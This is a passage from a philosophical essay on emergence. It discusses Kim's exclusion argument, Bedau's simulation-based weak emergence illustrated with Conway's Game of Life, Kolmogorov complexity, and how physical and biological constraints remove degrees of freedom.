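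Bennett suspects that this solution assumes more than it appears to. The powers must be the same powers, not just exactly alike, because two children can throw identical stones in exactly the same way and still overdetermine the breaking of a window. That seems to require powers to be things we can count and tell apart, like "pebbles in a bucket", and someone can believe in causes without believing in powers of that kind. Bennett also objects that Wilson simply defines weakly emergent features as having powers, so a critic who doubts that thirst causes anything will deny that it is weakly emergent.

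Wilson answers that talk of powers is only shorthand for what a feature contributes to an effect in given circumstances. Even someone who thinks causation is nothing more than regularity can talk about contributions and say that they overlap. The thirst and the brain state both cause the reach, and they share a contribution to it. Wilson agrees that her reply to Kim doesn't prove that thirst has any powers. She argues for that separately, from evidence about particular kinds of feature and, in some cases, from a loss of degrees of freedom.

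This answer handles the pebble example, but it leaves open what makes two contributions the same. Two stones also contribute to the same effect in the same circumstances. The relevant difference seems to be that the brain state guarantees the thirst, while neither stone guarantees the other. If so, Wilson's reply relies mostly on the fact that the thirst depends on the brain state.

Bennett's own proposal, which uses dependence more directly, is that two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would have produced it without the other. The two stones pass this test, but the thirst and the brain state fail it if the brain state guarantees the thirst with absolute necessity, because then the brain state could not have occurred without the thirst. Wilson objects that two children who agree to throw only if both do would still overdetermine the breaking, although neither would have thrown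 alone. This doesn't seem to refute the test, because if one child had violated the agreement and thrown without the other, the window would still have broken.

Wilson's better objection is that the test relies on absolute necessity. Some people who believe in weak emergence think that the same brain state could have had different powers under different laws, and so might have occurred without thirst. But both replies give us a reason to reject the extra assumption in Kim's argument. When a brick wall falls on a car and crushes it, the bricks crush the car and so does the wall, but nobody counts these as two independent accidents.

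McLaughlin still asks what the thirst contributes, given that the brain state is already enough to make the person reach for the glass. A common answer is that Kim assumes a cause must produce its effect, and that only one thing can do so. If causation instead depends on what would have happened without the cause, the thirst may be a better candidate than the brain state, because the person would still have reached for the glass in a slightly different brain state, but not without the thirst.

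Christian List and Peter Menzies use this kind of reasoning to argue that a mental state can cause behavior that its precise physical basis does not cause. Yates notes that an opponent can accept the comparison and conclude only that thirst gives a more general explanation, which also covers people in slightly different brain states. The brain state could still cause this particular reach. Which view is right depends on what causation is, and Kim's argument can't settle that question.

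### Whether shapes have powers of their own

Yates thinks that higher-level properties can have new powers without any mysterious forces. His main example is the shape of a water molecule. Each of its two bonds is slightly negative at the oxygen end and slightly positive at the hydrogen end. This separation of charge gives each bond a dipole moment, which has a size and a direction. The dipole moment of the whole molecule is 2*m* cos(θ/2), where *m* is the moment of one bond and θ is the angle between the bonds.

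In water, *m* is about 1.5 debye, the usual unit of dipole moment, and the angle is about 104.5 degrees, so the molecule's moment is about 1.84 debye. If the molecule were straight, the moments of its two bonds would point in opposite directions and cancel, as they do in carbon dioxide, which has two polar bonds but no overall dipole moment. Because water has an overall moment, its molecules turn to line up with an electric field. A microwave oven heats food by rapidly changing the field's direction, which keeps the molecules turning.

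Many things can have the same bent shape, including a large model made of metal spheres and rods. Yates argues that the shape gives each of them a conditional power, the power to line up with an electric field if its parts hold together and have the right charges. He also argues that the molecule doesn't get this power directly from its basic physical properties, because no one can derive the dipole moment from them without using the shape. Even a derivation that uses only the distances between atoms relies on the ratios of those distances, which encode the angle.

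If Yates is right, causal closure fails if "physical" covers only basic properties such as charge, but holds if it also covers the shapes and patterns that basic properties realize. He suggests that patterns in time may have similar powers. For example, groups of neurons may communicate better when their rhythms match, whatever the exact rate.

The argument about water is not very convincing. A physicist can calculate the dipole moment by multiplying each charge by its position and adding the results. The sideways contributions of the two hydrogen atoms cancel and their forward contributions add, so the calculation never uses the angle. Yates could correctly reply that the positions already contain the shape, but then the shape is nothing beyond the positions of the parts, and it is unclear why it should have any power beyond that of the parts in those positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia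 of Philosophy similarly suggests that a full microphysical description alone might explain each molecule's behavior.

Yates calls his example strong emergence because the shape has a power that its basis lacks. However, he accepts that the basic physical facts are enough to deduce both the shape and the dipole moment, so the example is compatible with the physical facts fixing everything else, which makes it weak emergence in the ordinary sense. He is still right that what a molecule can do depends on how its parts are arranged as much as on what they are.

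### Whether Kim makes emergence a matter of knowledge

Kim's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that thirst is an extra cause, independent of the brain state. But it doesn't show that thirst is unreal. If Kim is right that this instance of thirst is just the brain state playing its role, then the person is still thirsty, and the thirst still makes them reach.

Kim's argument also does not show that wholes can do only what their parts can do. In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Kim himself gave the example of a ten-kilogram table, which has causal powers that none of its smaller parts has. Someone can also call a feature of a system emergent without treating it as another cause. A constraint on the system might be such a feature, although Kim's argument would apply again if someone treated the constraint as an extra cause.

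The argument doesn't make higher-level facts depend on observers either, because none of its premises is about what anyone knows or can compute. An observer who accepted the premises and could follow every particle in the person's brain would still have to decide whether the thirst was identical to the brain state.

Lawhead nevertheless presents Kim's account of emergence as epistemic. Simone Gozzano, one of the critics to whom Wilson replies, reads Kim similarly, suggesting that if Kim is right, the high level is "just a measure of our ignorance". This reading has some basis. In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), Kim lists unpredictability and unexplainability among the main doctrines of emergentism. In his 1998 book, he also suggests that a functional definition may give us a new concept of a physical property rather than a new property.

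But a concept that groups several physical states together doesn't have to express ignorance, because someone who knew everything about those states could still use it. Kim's test for reduction is whether having a property consists in having something that plays a certain causal role, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If thirst passes that test, it did so before anyone knew anything about neurons, and if the way thirst feels fails, learning more about the brain will not change that. Lawhead's label therefore fits some of what Kim wrote about prediction and concepts, but not his account of reduction or the exclusion argument.

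## Behaviour that can be derived only by simulation

Bedau's account of emergence avoids Kim's argument because it adds no causes: everything the whole does comes from its parts acting on each other. Some features of the whole can be predicted from the parts with a short calculation. Bedau thinks others can be predicted only by working through everything the parts do, step by step, and these are the features he calls emergent.

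In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines weak emergence for a system S whose parts change according to a rule D, the "microdynamic". He counts a macrostate P as weakly emergent when the rule and the system's external conditions are enough to derive it, "but only by simulation", and in no other case. If S is closed and D is deterministic, the only external condition is S's initial state. If parts enter or leave S, the external conditions also include those entries and exits, and if D involves chance, they include the outcome of every chance event. Simulating S means applying D repeatedly, starting from the initial state, and checking at each step whether P holds. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead the simulation runs.

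Behaviour that can be derived only by simulation is a narrower category than weak emergence in general, because the physical facts also fix many features that anyone can calculate quickly. Bedau's example is Spreading Life, a grid in which a dead cell comes alive if it touches a live one, and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square with 2*n* + 1 cells on each side after *n* steps. After 1,000 steps the square contains 2,001 × 2,001 = 4,004,001 live cells, which anyone can calculate without simulating the steps. The size of the square is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

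### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life uses the same kind of grid with a different rule. Each cell has eight neighbors, including the diagonal ones, and all cells update at the same time. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive.

Some patterns are easy to work out. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbors and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical forever. A "glider" has five live cells, and it moves:

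```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the leftmost cell die because each has only one live neighbor. Two dead cells come alive, one just above the leftmost cell and the other just below the middle of the row of three. Each later step also kills two cells and brings two to life. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. None of the five original cells has stayed alive throughout, so the glider keeps its shape while its material changes, as a tornado does.

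The path of a lone glider isn't weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, even though gliders are a favorite example of emergence. Anyone who has worked through four steps can tell that after four million steps the glider will be a million cells further along the diagonal. Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern shaped roughly like the letter R. It grows irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders. It isn't obvious whether the growth will ever stop, but it does at step 1103. Apart from the gliders that have escaped, only blocks, flipping rows and other simple objects remain, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

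Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, running the R pentomino is the only way to find this out. That is a conjecture about a single pattern, but there are proofs about Life as a whole. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and other patterns can process them as logic gates do. Conway proved that someone could build a universal computer out of these pieces, so Life can run any program. No general method can therefore tell, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Such a method would also tell us whether any given program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved that impossible. Nor is there a quick formula, like the one for Spreading Life, that gives the state of every pattern after *n* steps. These results are about all patterns taken together, so they still allow shortcuts for particular patterns such as the glider.

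### Whether this emergence is just in the mind

Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, argues that emergence of this kind can be a feature of the world. On his account, the network of causes among the parts exists whatever anyone thinks about it, and some of these networks have a distinctive kind of complexity without having any new powers. This is his reply to one of the three objections he considers, which draws on the contrast with strong emergence. According to the objection, emergence is objective only if it involves irreducible downward causation, in which the whole influences its parts in a way that their own interactions don't explain. Emergence without it would be a matter of what people know.

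A second reason is that people may call things emergent only because they don't know a simpler explanation, as they did with the flocking that stopped surprising them. But for Bedau, a feature isn't emergent if there is a shortcut for deriving it, even one nobody has discovered. Features that are emergent in his sense also have a full explanation in terms of the system's parts. Someone who has followed the R pentomino for 1,103 steps knows exactly why it stopped growing, and knowing this doesn't make the stopping any less emergent.

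Even Bedau's hypothetical supercalculator couldn't avoid what he calls "crawling the causal web", so the complexity of the explanation doesn't depend on human limits. *Weak Emergence and Complexity* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2010) quotes his claim that the explanation can't be compressed because of "the objective complexity of the local micro-causal interactions".

I find no fault with these replies as far as they go, but the answer about ignorance has a cost.

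If a behaviour is emergent only when there is no shortcut to simulating it, then failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence of emergence, as it was for Broad and silver chloride. The definition also has to exclude programs that contain the answer without deriving it from the rule, such as a one-line program that prints "1103".

### What counts as a simulation

The phrase "only by simulation" seems to refer to something a reasoner does, which raises the question of whether anyone can define it without mentioning a particular reasoner. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain quotes the philosopher Alan Baker's comparison with irrational numbers, which nobody can express as a ratio of two whole numbers, however good they are at arithmetic.

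The comparison fails because "simulation" is not as precise as "ratio of two whole numbers". The rule of Life specifies what the parts are and how long a step lasts, but a stock market has no such rule. Its parts could be investors, firms or the neurons in investors' heads, and Bedau accepts that the division into micro and macro "shifts with our interests". Weather changes continuously, so any simulation of it in steps skips some of what happens.

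Even in Life, the boundary between simulation and shortcut is unclear. Nobody who runs the R pentomino updates the infinite empty grid around it. An argument is also needed to show that the blocks remaining at step 1103 will stay there forever, because no finite number of steps could show this. Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, stores what happened to a group of cells and reuses the result whenever the same group appears again. On very regular patterns it can jump ahead by billions of steps, and it is hard to say whether this is a fast simulation or a shortcut.

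Bedau handles unclear cases by treating emergence as a matter of degree. Deriving a feature might require an infinite simulation or a finite one, or there might be a shortcut that exists in principle but is useless in practice. A more precise measure would be how fast the number of basic operations must grow as someone predicts further ahead. This doesn't depend on who does the calculating, but it does depend on the choice of parts and steps. Baker's comparison therefore seems right for the Game of Life, but for markets and weather it seems right only after someone has chosen how to describe their parts and steps.

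### Wilson's objection

Wilson has a different objection, which Berenstain discusses at length. Even if a macrostate can be derived only by simulation, it may still be nothing over and above the arrangement of the parts. Wilson thinks metaphysical emergence has to block this kind of reduction, so she requires an emergent feature to have a different set of powers from its base. By that standard, Bedau's account is about what we can know rather than about metaphysical emergence.

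Bedau accepts that weakly emergent phenomena are "ontologically dependent on and reducible to micro phenomena", and claims only that their explanations have a certain independence. Berenstain defends him by arguing that a limit that holds for all possible observers is probably due to a fact about the world. For example, no mathematician, however clever, could pair off the real numbers with the natural numbers, because Cantor proved that no such pairing exists.

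Both of them have a point, because Wilson's question combines whether the lack of a shortcut is objective with whether the pattern is distinct from the cells. If there really is no shortcut to deriving a pattern, even an unlimited observer couldn't find one, so the emergence is non-epistemic. But this doesn't make the pattern something distinct from the cells. Similarly, the length of the shortest path through a maze is a fact about the maze rather than the person lost in it, but it doesn't add anything to the walls. Berenstain's examples from mathematics support the claim that the limits are objective, but not the further claim that macrostates are partly independent of their parts.

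### States with no pattern

Suppose we change Life's rule so that a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbors are alive now. From almost any starting pattern, a churning mixture of live and dead cells spreads across the grid. Bedau calls it a random "slime". He counts its exact behavior as weakly emergent, because we can find out which cells will be alive only by simulating it.

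Berenstain objects that no one wanted the concept of emergence for cases like this, because the slime shows no organization that needs explaining. She cites two kinds of case from the philosopher Paul Humphreys that Bedau's definition can count as emergence. In one, a grid starts in a random state and stays random throughout. In the other, it starts in an ordered state and ends in a random one.

Thorén and Gerlee raise the opposite worry, that the definition may exclude the systems people most want to include. Complex systems often obey laws at the higher level. Gliders move diagonally, for example, and soldier ants defend the colony. Anyone who knows such a law can make predictions without simulating every part. If these predictions count as shortcuts, only systems without much structure, such as chaotic ones, are weakly emergent.

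Bedau replies that only an exact derivation from the facts about the parts counts as a shortcut, which rules out most higher-level laws because people learn them by watching many runs. Thorén and Gerlee suggest instead that the law itself emerges, and that the question is whether anyone can derive it without simulation. Both answers allow the behaviour of structured systems to count as emergent, but they also allow the slime's behaviour to count.

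Berenstain repairs the definition by adding a condition, so that a macrostate is weakly emergent if it is derivable only by simulation and is also algorithmically compressible. A macrostate is algorithmically compressible if it can be completely reconstructed from a description shorter than its bitmap, which records the state of each cell with one bit. If the slime has no such description, it no longer qualifies as weakly emergent.

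The incompressibility of a state is easy to confuse with the need for simulation, because Bedau also uses "incompressible" for a derivation with no shortcut. A long derivation can end in a very simple state, as when a pattern changes for a thousand steps and then dies out. An incompressible state can also be derived without simulation, contrary to what Berenstain says. Under a rule that leaves every cell unchanged, a random grid stays random, and predicting it takes no work.

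### How short a description can be

Berenstain illustrates compressibility with a grid of 12 by 12 cells, 28 of them black. The bitmap takes 144 bits. She says that making every cell white by default and then identifying the black ones takes only 29 bits. But identifying one cell among 144 takes about 7.2 bits, not one, so a list of 28 cells takes about 201 bits, which is longer than the bitmap.

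A better method is to number all the ways of choosing 28 cells out of 144 and give the number of the one that matches the grid. There are about 2⁹⁹ ways, so this takes about 99 bits, plus about 7 more to say that there are 28 black cells. The total of about 106 is less than the bitmap's 144, so Berenstain is right that the grid is compressible, but wrong that having more white cells than black guarantees it. With 71 black cells, the same method takes about 140 bits for the choice and 7 for the count, or about 147 in total, which is more than the bitmap.

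To make compressibility objective, Berenstain turns to Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer *U* print *x* and stop:

K_U(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* }

A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it. Most long strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

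Berenstain says that this measure doesn't depend on the choice of computer. More exactly, for any two universal computers *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that K_U(*x*) and K_V(*x*) differ by at most *c* for every string *x*, because a translator of fixed length lets one computer run programs written for the other. The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can easily be larger than 144. A programmer could even design a universal computer that prints Berenstain's grid when given a single bit. Her condition is especially sensitive to the choice of computer because it requires only that a description be shorter than the bitmap, by any amount.

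Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no program can work it out for every string. If one could, someone could write another program, a few thousand bits long, that uses it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. A program of a few thousand bits would then have printed a string that requires more than a million, which is a contradiction. We can show that a string is compressible by finding a short program for it, but we usually can't prove that none exists. This isn't a serious problem for Berenstain, since a string can have a definite complexity that nobody can compute.

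### Whether the repair works

The more serious problem is that the slime is compressible, which makes it far from random in Kolmogorov's sense, although it looks random. Suppose it grows from a random patch of 400 cells until it covers a million. Its bitmap takes a million bits, but a program can reproduce it exactly from the rule, the 400 starting cells and the number of steps, which together take perhaps a few thousand bits.

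The same goes for anything that a short rule produces from a short starting state. Thorén and Gerlee mention the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that has low complexity because a very short program draws it. Berenstain's condition therefore doesn't exclude Humphreys's case in which an ordered state turns into a random-looking one. It can exclude his other case, in which the grid is random from the start, because the recipe has to include a starting state that may be as long as the result. But whether a state is emergent shouldn't depend on whether the randomness was there from the start.

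Berenstain's condition also fits some macrostates badly. It seems to be about complete arrangements of cells, which are microstates. Whether the R pentomino grows forever, for example, is a yes-or-no question, and a one-bit answer has no bitmap to compress.

One could try to save the repair by limiting the time a description takes to unpack. Thorén and Gerlee describe a related measure by the physicist Charles Bennett, which uses the running time of the shortest program rather than its length. The recipe for the slime is short but slow to unpack, because following it means running the whole simulation. The remains of the R pentomino have a description that is both short and fast to unpack. Excluding the gliders, they consist of 19 objects in a region of 5,559 cells. Each object's position takes about 13 bits, and its type and orientation a few more, so the whole description takes about 350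 bits, and a computer can draw the remains from it immediately.

With such a limit, an emergent state would be slow to derive from the beginning but quick to reconstruct from a short description. This definition is closer to what Berenstain wanted. It would exclude the slime if nobody could find a short description that allows quick reconstruction, though someone would have to decide what counts as quick.

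### Real patterns

Berenstain took the idea of compressibility from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every element. He also allowed descriptions that get some details wrong. For example, someone might describe a region of Life as empty except for three gliders, although it also contains a few stray cells. Someone else might include the stray cells, giving a longer description with no errors. Both descriptions are shorter than a list of every cell, and Dennett thought only our interests can decide between them.

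Berenstain concludes that Dennett makes patterns depend on us, but that doesn't seem to follow. Our interests determine how many errors we tolerate. Once we set a limit, however, it is a matter of fact whether a description of a given length stays within it. Two people who set different limits will use different patterns, and both patterns can exist.

Berenstain adopts a stricter test that James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it also holds for cases outside the data used to find it. An analyst can draw any number of curves through past stock prices, but few of them will fit next month's. The pattern must also be more efficient than the bitmap, and some physically possible observer must need it to keep track of something about the data. This last condition excludes arbitrary combinations, such as an object made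 of Socrates' nose and the Eiffel Tower, because anything we could predict about that object we could predict from the nose and the tower separately.

Gliders do well on this test because the rule that they move one cell diagonally every four steps also holds for unobserved gliders, as long as nothing gets in their way. The slime is a mixed case. It keeps spreading, which is a projectible pattern that Bedau treats as a law. But the exact arrangement of its cells doesn't seem to be a further pattern, because the recipe that reproduces it only repeats the rule for the cells. The test separates the slime from the gliders better than compressibility alone does.

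Ladyman and Ross refer to possible observers, so a pattern can be real even if nobody observes it. If a computer ran Life with its screen off, the gliders would move the same way, and the short description of their movement would still be correct.

However, an unlimited observer who tracked every cell wouldn't need the glider. Ladyman and Ross can reply that physics, not human weakness, rules out such an observer. But then whether a glider is real depends partly on how powerful an observer could be. If physics allowed a more powerful one, the glider would fail the test, although it would move across the grid exactly as before. It seems better to treat the need for a pattern as a reason to study it, and to judge whether it is real by whether the description is shorter and stays true.

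## Physical constraints and lost degrees of freedom

A short description of a system often stays true because something stops the parts from moving independently. Mechanics describes this exactly in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify a system's state. A constraint can reduce their number.

A bead that can float anywhere in a room has three degrees of freedom, because it takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, to give its position. Now suppose the bead slides along a rigid wire bent into an upright circle of radius *R*. If we measure from the center of the circle, with *z* as height, the bead's position always satisfies two equations:

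*y* = 0

*x*² + *z*² = *R*²

The first equation keeps the bead in the plane of the circle, and the second keeps it at distance *R* from the center. Each removes one degree of freedom, and the one left is the angle θ between the bead and the bottom of the circle. Physicists usually count only positions as degrees of freedom. The complete state also includes velocities, so it takes six numbers for the free bead and two for the bead on the wire. In general, *N* particles under *k* independent constraints of this kind have 3*N* − *k* degrees of freedom. For example, two particles at the ends of a rigid rod have five.

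The wire keeps the bead on the circle by pushing it. Without friction, the wire pushes a bead of mass *m* and speed *v* toward the center with a force of *mg* cos θ + *mv*²/*R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. We can predict the motion without knowing this force, because it doesn't appear in the equation for the bead's angular acceleration, θ″ = −(*g*/*R*) sin θ. As Winning points out in *Mechanistic Causation and Constraints*, a constraint still exists after the equations are rewritten like this. Here it remains in the new equation as the radius *R*.

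Real wires bend slightly, so the constraint is only approximate. An unlimited observer who tracked every atom in the wire could predict the bead's path without mentioning a constraint. But this observer would also find that the bead always stays very close to the circle, so the constraint is not a result of limited knowledge.

Constraints differ from initial conditions and boundary conditions. An initial condition is a system's starting state, such as the bead's first angle and speed. A boundary condition specifies what happens at a system's edge, for example that both ends of a guitar string stay still. The wire is a constraint because it is built into the system's structure and limits the bead's motion wherever the bead starts. Writers on emergence often call all three "boundary conditions", which has caused some confusion.

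### Harnessing the laws of physics

In *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used boundary conditions to argue that machines and living things are irreducible to physics and chemistry. Every part of a sewing machine obeys the laws of physics, but those laws don't determine the shapes of the parts. If the machine breaks, the same laws still hold, and only the restriction it imposed is gone. Polanyi concluded that two principles control a machine: the laws that govern its material and the design that harnesses them.

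Polanyi calls a machine's design a boundary condition, and holds that a boundary condition is "always extraneous to the process which it delimits". When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, for example, he chose the angle rather than deriving it from the laws of mechanics. An organism's structure also channels physical and chemical processes so that its organs can work. Polanyi therefore concludes that this structure is extraneous to the laws of physics and chemistry too.

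Polanyi's best example is DNA. Any of four bases can occupy each position along the molecule, so ten positions allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences. Polanyi assumes that chemical forces favor no sequence over any other. In a crystal, by contrast, the forces between the atoms determine the pattern. If chemical forces determined the sequence of bases in the same way, DNA could not carry information.

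Polanyi doesn't think every whole with new features is irreducible. For example, he says gravity accounts for the Sun's spherical shape, which its parts lack. Blachowicz (2013) objects in *The Constraint Interpretation of Physical Emergence* that the Sun's shape also depends on boundary conditions, such as how close together its parts are.

Blachowicz seems right about this, and it shows why Polanyi has difficulty limiting his conclusion to machines and life. Boundary conditions are everywhere. A valley confines a river, and a test tube confines a chemical reaction. Polanyi separates these cases from machines by what interests us. With a test tube we care about the reaction, but with a machine we care about the boundary and what it achieves. He accepts that we can sometimes turn one type into the other by shifting our attention. Yet he also claims that there is a discontinuity in nature between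 machines and living things and everything else, which a difference in what interests people can't establish.

The argument also doesn't support strong emergence, since Polanyi says that boundary conditions don't interfere with the laws of physics and chemistry. He does suggest that the growth of an embryo requires causes beyond physics and chemistry, and that consciousness transcends both. But neither claim follows from the fact that the laws leave boundary conditions open.

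In 1970, the physicist and theoretical biologist Howard Pattee remarked that the secret of a computer, if there is one, is in the "unlikely constraints" that make the laws of mechanics and electricity produce such specific and reliable results. Nobody learns that secret by hearing that the computer obeys those laws. Pattee described a constraint as a permanent loss of degrees of freedom in a collection of matter. Unlike a constraint, an initial condition affects how a collection of particles behaves but doesn't hold it together.

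Pattee later added that calling something a constraint takes two descriptions, one in which the bead could be anywhere in the room and another in which it can only be on the circle. Without the first description, the wire would have no alternatives to exclude. Like "two heads", a constraint is therefore relative to a choice of descriptions, but not to what anyone knows.

### Whether the argument is trivial

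The philosopher Ronald Giere replied to Polanyi in 1968 using the example of the solar system. The planets' present positions and velocities follow from the laws of mechanics together with their positions and velocities at some other time. Giere therefore thought it misleading to say that the structure of the solar system transcends those laws.

Polanyi could correctly answer that the state at the other time doesn't follow from the laws alone either, but this is true of everything. The laws alone don't determine where a pile of rubble is, and no one thinks this makes the rubble emergent. Reductionists also don't usually claim that the laws alone are enough. Their supervenience claim already includes the arrangement of the parts, and a machine's structure is such an arrangement.

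It is also hard to draw a sharp line between laws and the conditions we add to them. According to Galileo's law, an object dropped from height *h* lands after a time √(2*h*/*g*). We have to supply the height. But as Blachowicz notes, the law already includes a fact about the Earth, because *g* has its familiar value only near the Earth's surface. Similarly, Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses, is a special case of a more general law that also allows other orbits. So whether a fact counts as part of a law or as a condition depends on how general a law we start with.

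Blachowicz accepts that the height of a fall is a trivial example. He calls such constraints "non-constitutive", because an object is the same object whatever height it falls from. Others are "constitutive", meaning they make a thing what it is. A molecule of sulfuric acid, for example, consists of two hydrogen atoms, one sulfur atom and four oxygen atoms in a particular arrangement, without which there would be no such molecule. Blachowicz argues that no one can derive this kind of constraint from physical laws alone, and that this is a real, nontrivial case of emergence.

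Blachowicz thinks a physical entity needs two features. Its parts must hold each other in a stable balance, so that it lasts and moves as a unit, and they must differ in ways that matter to what it is. A rock is stable but lacks the second feature, because smashing it only produces smaller rocks, whereas smashing a molecule or an organism destroys it. Blachowicz is also inclined to exclude clocks, because their makers shape them from uniform pieces of metal, and the metal's atomic structure plays no part in how the gears fit together. On his view, emergent entities include atoms and even protons, and scientists can often predict their properties from the parts and the constraints on them.

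This is a better distinction than Polanyi's, because whether atoms hold each other in place doesn't depend on our interests. But it doesn't fit well with the claim that emergent features are those that can't be derived from the laws. Given the particles, the laws largely determine the balance of forces in a molecule. Blachowicz himself says that one proton, one neutron and one electron form a stable arrangement in only one way, as a deuterium atom. No law determines the height of the window from which someone drops an object, so the trivial constraint is the harder one to derive.

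Blachowicz could reply that the laws don't determine which particles are present, but they don't determine this for the rock either. A molecule seems to differ from a pile of rubble in that its parts restrict each other's motion in a lasting and organized way. We can say this without claiming that the restriction can't be derived.

### Reduced, restricted and eliminated

Wilson has a stricter account of how constraints could produce emergence. In work from 2010 that Blachowicz discusses, she distinguished three things that can happen to the degrees of freedom of a system's parts.

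A degree of freedom is "reduced" when it takes a constant value, as when a particle can move only in a plane and its position perpendicular to that plane never changes. (This is different from reducing one science to another.) It is "restricted" when it can vary only within a range, like the distance between two bonded atoms in a molecule, whose bond can stretch only a little. It is "eliminated" when the characteristic states of the whole no longer depend on it.

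Wilson's example of elimination, which Emery (2024) quotes in *Metaphysical Emergence within Physics*, is a metal sphere that carries an electric charge. The field of a cloud of free charges depends on where each charge is. On an isolated metal sphere, the extra charges repel each other and spread evenly over the surface. The field at a distance *r* from the center, outside the sphere, is then

*E* = *Q* / (4πε₀*r*²)

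where *Q* is the total charge and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The positions of the particles inside the sphere make no difference to this field.

According to Wilson, only the elimination of degrees of freedom produces weak emergence. A particle confined to a plane still has a height, which can figure in the laws that govern free particles. But the classical description of a billiard ball omits the spins of its electrons, which the quantum laws for those electrons require. Wilson (2024) explains in *Replies* that this omission is why the ball can't be reduced to its particles. Its characteristic states lack some of the information that the lower-level laws require, so it can't be identical with anything those laws describe, even if the lower-level laws and conditions determine everything about it. Wilson also takes laws to express what things can do, so an object with fewer degrees of freedom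 has fewer powers than the system of its parts, as her subset account of weak emergence requires.

An obvious objection is that leaving the spins out of a description doesn't remove them from the ball. Counting the heads in a row of coins leaves out which coins show heads, but the coins are still in a particular order. Someone who thinks the ball just is its particles can say that some facts about those particles, such as how they move as a group, don't depend on the spins. Wilson would answer that classical laws correspond to a real division in nature, and that the ball's characteristic states are the ones those laws describe. But she says she has no general account of what makes such a division real. Without one, eliminating degrees of freedom shows that the ball's motion is objectively independent of certain details, but not that the ball is distinct from its particles.

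Gliders, which Wilson also suggests may be weakly emergent in this way, are an even less clear case. We can work out the state of every cell on the grid from a lone glider's position, direction and stage in its four-step cycle. So this short description contains all the information needed to apply the rule of Life.

Wilson is reluctant to count molecules as emergent because their bonds only restrict the atoms' degrees of freedom, rather than eliminating any. Blachowicz objects that requiring elimination is too strict. If a bond restricts an atom to a range so small that we can ignore it, he says, we may as well treat that degree of freedom as eliminated.

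Whether we can ignore a molecule's vibrations depends on which behavior we want to explain. The bonds in water vapor stretch and bend only slightly, so we can usually treat the molecule as rigid when calculating how it turns in an electric field. But these vibrations also let water vapor absorb infrared radiation, which is why it warms the planet. So a molecule might count as emergent with respect to one behavior and not another. This is a problem for a theory about which objects are emergent, but not for the claim that particular features of an object are independent of particular details.

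Emery asks how unlikely it must be that a detail matters before that detail counts as eliminated. The exact positions and velocities of the particles in a coffee mug almost never affect how the mug as a whole moves, but physics allows a very improbable arrangement in which the mug rises off the table. In the charged sphere, by contrast, the interior particles make no difference at all. Emery suggests that weak emergence might come in degrees, so that a school bus would be more emergent than a mug. Wilson thinks this is worth exploring, and notes that the laws of the higher-level sciences usually allow exceptions anyway. That seems right, since an imperfect constraint, such as the slightly flexible wire, can still be real.

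Emery also wonders why Wilson relies on quantum mechanics, since we can predict the mug's motion without knowing each particle's position, even if we treat the particles as classical. Wilson agrees that the base doesn't have to be fundamental, and says she chose the quantum case mainly because physicists already accept that spins aren't needed to describe ordinary objects.

Emery suggests that a system with more degrees of freedom than its parts might be strongly emergent, and she offers an entangled pair of particles as a candidate. She also considers the opposite reading, that the individual particles are weakly emergent from the pair, since the pair's state fixes theirs but not vice versa. Wilson doubts that there are clear cases of new degrees of freedom. Some philosophers have proposed order parameters, quantities that describe how organized a system is, as examples. The magnetization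 of a piece of iron is an order parameter, but it is the sum of the atoms' magnetic moments, so it adds no independent quantity to a complete description of the atoms.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Polanyi tried to say what is special about organisms, but his answer depended on what people find interesting. Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich, Alvaro Moreno and Maël Montévil, who work on the philosophy and theory of biology, have a more promising answer. They argue that the constraints in an organism keep each other in existence.

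In *Biological Organisation as Closure of Constraints* (2015), Montévil and Mossio define a constraint on a process as something that changes how the process goes, but whose relevant features the process leaves unchanged over the period in question. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up by it. Over a longer period the enzyme breaks down, and the cell has to replace it. One constraint depends on another if the second constrains the process that produces or repairs the first.

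A set of constraints has closure if each member depends on at least one other member and helps to maintain at least one other. This is unrelated to causal closure, the thesis about physical causes. An organism whose constraints have closure is still open to its surroundings, since matter and energy must keep flowing through it.

The heart and blood vessels are a simple example, because they help to maintain each other. Over a few heartbeats, the vessels direct the flow of blood while their walls stay much the same. Without them, blood would not carry oxygen to where the body needs it. Over weeks and months, the walls survive only because the heart keeps blood moving, which supplies their cells with oxygen and nutrients. The heart muscle would itself die within hours if the coronary arteries stopped supplying it. A complete account would also include the lungs, the gut and much else, because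 the heart and vessels can't keep each other alive on their own.

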